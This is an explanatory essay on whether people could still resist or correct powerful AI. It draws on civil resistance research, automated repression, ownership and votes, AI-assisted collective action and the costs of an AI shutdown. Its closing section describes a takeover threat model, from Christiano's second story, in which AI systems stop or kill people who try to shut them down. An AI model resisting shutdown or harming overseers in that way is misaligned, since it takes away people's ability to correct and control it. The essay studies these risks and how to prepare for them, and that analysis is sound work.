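The best-known research on popular resistance concerns attempts to overthrow governments or win independence. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that the nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often. Chenoweth later extended the count to 565 campaigns that had ended by 2019.

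| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference to how many people take part. More people can join a boycott than a guerrilla army, and a large, varied movement has more connections to the people a ruler depends on. Chenoweth (2025), in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, calls these people "pillars of support". They include soldiers, police, business leaders, civil servants and state media, and a ruler who loses enough of them can no longer govern.

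Serbia is the standard example. In 2000, huge crowds gathered in Belgrade after President Slobodan Milošević tried to steal an election. Police ignored an order to fire on them, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. Milošević resigned. In South Africa, strikes, boycotts and sanctions led many white business owners to voice support for the movement against apartheid.

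Later researchers have found serious weaknesses in the statistics. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, points out that a failed armed revolt usually leaves a record, while a peaceful movement that fizzles out may leave none, so the data probably miss many peaceful failures. In his simulations, adding just one missing peaceful failure was enough, on average, to overturn the book's main statistical result. Chenoweth and Stephan had run a harsher-looking test, counting half of the violent campaigns as peaceful failures, and violent campaigns still did no better than peaceful ones. But that test did not adjust for other differences between the campaigns.

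In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) found that Chenoweth and Stephan's book had misreported some results in ways that favoured its argument, and that reasonable changes to the analysis removed the advantage of nonviolence. They stress that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026.

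The main question here is whether withdrawing cooperation can defeat a powerful opponent at all, not whether peaceful resistance works better than violence. That remains possible even if the criticism is right, because the police in Belgrade did refuse to fire. But if the data leave out many peaceful failures, the true success rate is below 51%. People may also be more likely to rise up when a government already looks weak, in which case the campaigns deserve only part of the credit for their successes.

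### Why campaigns now fail more often

Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time between 2010 and 2019, when violent campaigns succeeded 8% of the time. In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%, and movements relied too little on strikes and too much on marches, which social media had made easy to organise. By 2025 Chenoweth gave more weight to what governments had learned. Violent campaigns were also failing more often, which suggests a cause beyond the peaceful movements' own choices.

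Governments have worked hard to stop their supporters from changing sides. They teach police that protesters are foreign agents, pay off insiders and purge anyone whose loyalty they doubt. Some bring in forces from abroad, as Bahrain did with Saudi troops. Bahrain is also an exception to Chenoweth's rule of thumb that governments almost always give way once 3.5% of the population takes part in a campaign's largest event.

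These figures don't directly measure how people would fare against AI companies, because they come from attempts to remove whole governments. A campaign for an AI safety law asks for much less. But Chenoweth reports that movements for more limited reforms, such as labour and environmental campaigns, have also been failing more often.

### When there is nobody left to refuse

A ruler with automated police would not have to worry about officers refusing to act against relatives in the crowd. Suppose a crackdown needs 1,000 officers and fails if more than 200 refuse, and each officer independently has a 30% chance of refusing. About 300 would refuse, so the crackdown would almost certainly fail. If one operator with the same 30% chance of refusing commands 1,000 armed drones instead, the crackdown has a 70% chance of going ahead. The ruler can raise that chance by choosing the operator carefully,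 since finding one loyal person is much easier than finding 800.

Automation also weakens quieter kinds of refusal. Civil servants can leak a document, lose a file or take months over an order they think is wrong. An AI that processes every order immediately removes those delays, and far fewer people see the order and could leak it. But fully automated repression is still a forecast. Chenoweth said in 2025 that governments were using AI mainly for propaganda, surveillance and dividing their opponents, rather than for preventing defections.

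Two things could preserve some of the power people have had to stop a ruler by refusing orders. Machines will need people to build, repair and update them until other machines can do it, and a few engineers could disable an entire force by refusing. Developers could also train police and military AI to reject unlawful orders. Such an AI might refuse more reliably than frightened young officers do, but only if the ruler could not retrain or replace it, and both the training and that protection would have to be in place before they were needed.

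### Law, ownership and votes

People can have power without working. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. In most years since 2011, Britain has raised its state pension by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%. Shareholders collect dividends from companies they don't work for. If people own the AI, its profits could make them richer than ever.

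Duvenaud doubts that ownership would protect people for long. He compares future owners to kings who became figureheads and to the English aristocracy, who held land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Owners also need the state's courts and police to enforce their claims, and the state may no longer need the owners. However, he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep a small share of the income forever.

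The comparison with kings also suggests that people would notice and fight, because English kings lost much of their power in open conflict rather than through a quiet, gradual decline. Parliament's supporters defeated Charles I in a civil war and executed him in 1649, and James II fled after an invasion in 1688.

On paper, the pension savers own the fund's shares, and the returns go toward their retirement, but the firm votes those shares on their behalf and its AI decides how. A law that let savers tell the firm how to vote would give them some influence. It would help most if they used it while judges and regulators could still enforce their instructions without the AI's help.

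People may also be able to regain influence they have lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes having little influence from permanent disempowerment, in which people have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI does not necessarily lead to permanent disempowerment. Harvard Magazine describes a study of 96 episodes of weakening democracy between 1900 and 2019. Nearly 70% ended in authoritarian rule, but other research found that most countries where democracy broke down in this way, especially in the last 30 years, eventually turned back toward democracy. Their rulers still needed human soldiers and workers, though, so a government that needed neither might be much harder to remove.

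### Does AI make it easier to act together?

Tom Davidson, who has written about AI takeovers, is more optimistic about late correction. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerged. Like Christiano and Shulman, he expects truthful AI assistants to warn leaders, and he thinks handing decisions to aligned AI could increase people's effective control. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* writes that people are usually short-sighted but sometimes act against their immediate incentives.

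Even after a warning, people still face a collective action problem. If an AI assistant did all the paperwork and cut the cost of joining the savers' campaign from £20 to a penny, joining would still cost each saver more than the fifth of a penny they could expect to gain from it.

AI could help more by arranging conditional promises. Each saver's assistant could privately pledge to move her money if 600,000 others do the same, and nobody would have to act or reveal an opinion until enough people had signed. This would work well for savers who want to join but are afraid of being alone, like the people in Granovetter's crowds. It would be less effective with those who hope to benefit without joining. If 700,000 people are likely to sign, any one of them can decline and still expect the campaign to go ahead.

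The firm would have capable AI too. It could identify the 1,000 savers doing most of the organising and offer each of them £5,000 to stop. That would cost £5 million, a quarter of 1% of the £2 billion at stake. The firm could also send every other saver a reason to wait tailored to them. Better tools help both sides, but the firm needs to persuade only a few people, while the campaign needs to persuade hundreds of thousands.

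Duvenaud thinks AI could make citizens so good at protesting that governments would stop allowing it. He imagines 30% or 40% of people with no job, plenty of free time and AI to help them organise. A government that let them all protest as freely as people do today might collapse, so it would restrict their rights, and it would no longer need them to move around freely for work. People living on government payments might also fight each other over a fixed budget, though he concedes they could campaign together for a bigger one.

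Chenoweth describes a group that trained an algorithm to search video from Russian polling stations in 2018. The algorithm found hundreds of cases of ballot-box stuffing, in far more footage than volunteers could have watched. But Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian (2026), in *AI for Democracy Movements*, report that authoritarian governments and other opponents of democracy movements already benefit from adopting AI early. Activists and researchers at their workshop agreed that AI could take over routine work, but disagreed about whether it would strengthen or weaken the personal relationships that hold movements together.

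Whether late resistance can work depends largely on who controls the AI. A saver whose assistant runs on her own computer can plan a boycott in private. A company's assistant may report her if the company shares its records with the government, or refuse to help if the company has trained it to avoid politics. The kind of problem matters too. AI can make it much easier for a million strangers to find each other, but the four companies racing to build risky AI already know each other and can afford good lawyers. They need a way to check that all of them have stopped and a fair way to share the cost of stopping. AI inspectors could help check if every company trusted them.

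### What it would cost to switch AI off

AI runs on physical equipment. Large data centres need so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide, and a government can cut their power without understanding anything about the AI inside. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies nearly all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Governments could therefore also stop the supply of new chips and let AI shrink as the old ones wore out. If a fifth of them failed each year, the share still working after five years would be

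0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

That would give hospitals and schools time to train people again. But it would be too slow in an emergency, and better software could let the remaining chips do more.

Suddenly shutting down AI does more harm as people come to depend on it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The company withdrew the update within hours, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took days. They could do this because they knew how the computers should work and everything else was still running. After a shutdown of AI, hospitals might have no staff who could diagnose patients without it, and food warehouses might have no record of what to send where.

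Consider a country of 50 million people whose AI might kill all of them. If switching it off would cost 500 lives, then a government that cared only about saving lives, and was sure the shutdown would work, should do it once the risk exceeds

500 / 50,000,000 = 0.001%.

If people wait until a shutdown would kill 500,000 people, the risk has to exceed 1% for the shutdown to be justified. If the shutdown also has only a 50% chance of working, the risk has to exceed 2%. That threshold is still low for a danger this large, so a late shutdown could be justified despite the deaths it would cause.

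A government would find it very hard to order the shutdown, though. The people who died in it would be known, and their families would blame the government, while nobody could prove that the AI would have killed anyone. The case for a shutdown is also much weaker if people stand to lose influence or income rather than their lives, because no government would let 500,000 people die to correct pension payments.

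Payments might be easier to replace than hospitals. In 1970 a strike closed Ireland's main banks for more than six months. People kept paying each other with cheques that no bank could clear, and shopkeepers and publicans decided whose cheques to accept. Trade continued because they knew their customers. The same method would work badly in a city where people bought everything from automated shops.

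Governments can make a late shutdown less harmful by preparing for it early. They could require hospitals to practise working without AI, stockpile food, keep backup records on paper, and separate essential services so that shutting down an AI trading system does not disrupt ambulances. They could also keep older AI models ready to take over, which would help only if those models did not share the fault.

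Somebody still has to carry out an order to shut the AI systems down. In Christiano's second story, the systems stop or kill people who try to intervene, so being able in principle to cut the power is not much use. A power station with a manual switch and human guards is safer than one controlled over the network. If only one country shuts its systems down, copies of the same AI may keep running abroad.

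The pension savers need a much smaller shutdown. If the regulator had kept one fund under human management and a separate copy of every saver's record, it could freeze the AI's trades while still sending out next week's payments. It would then have time to find out what the savings were really worth.
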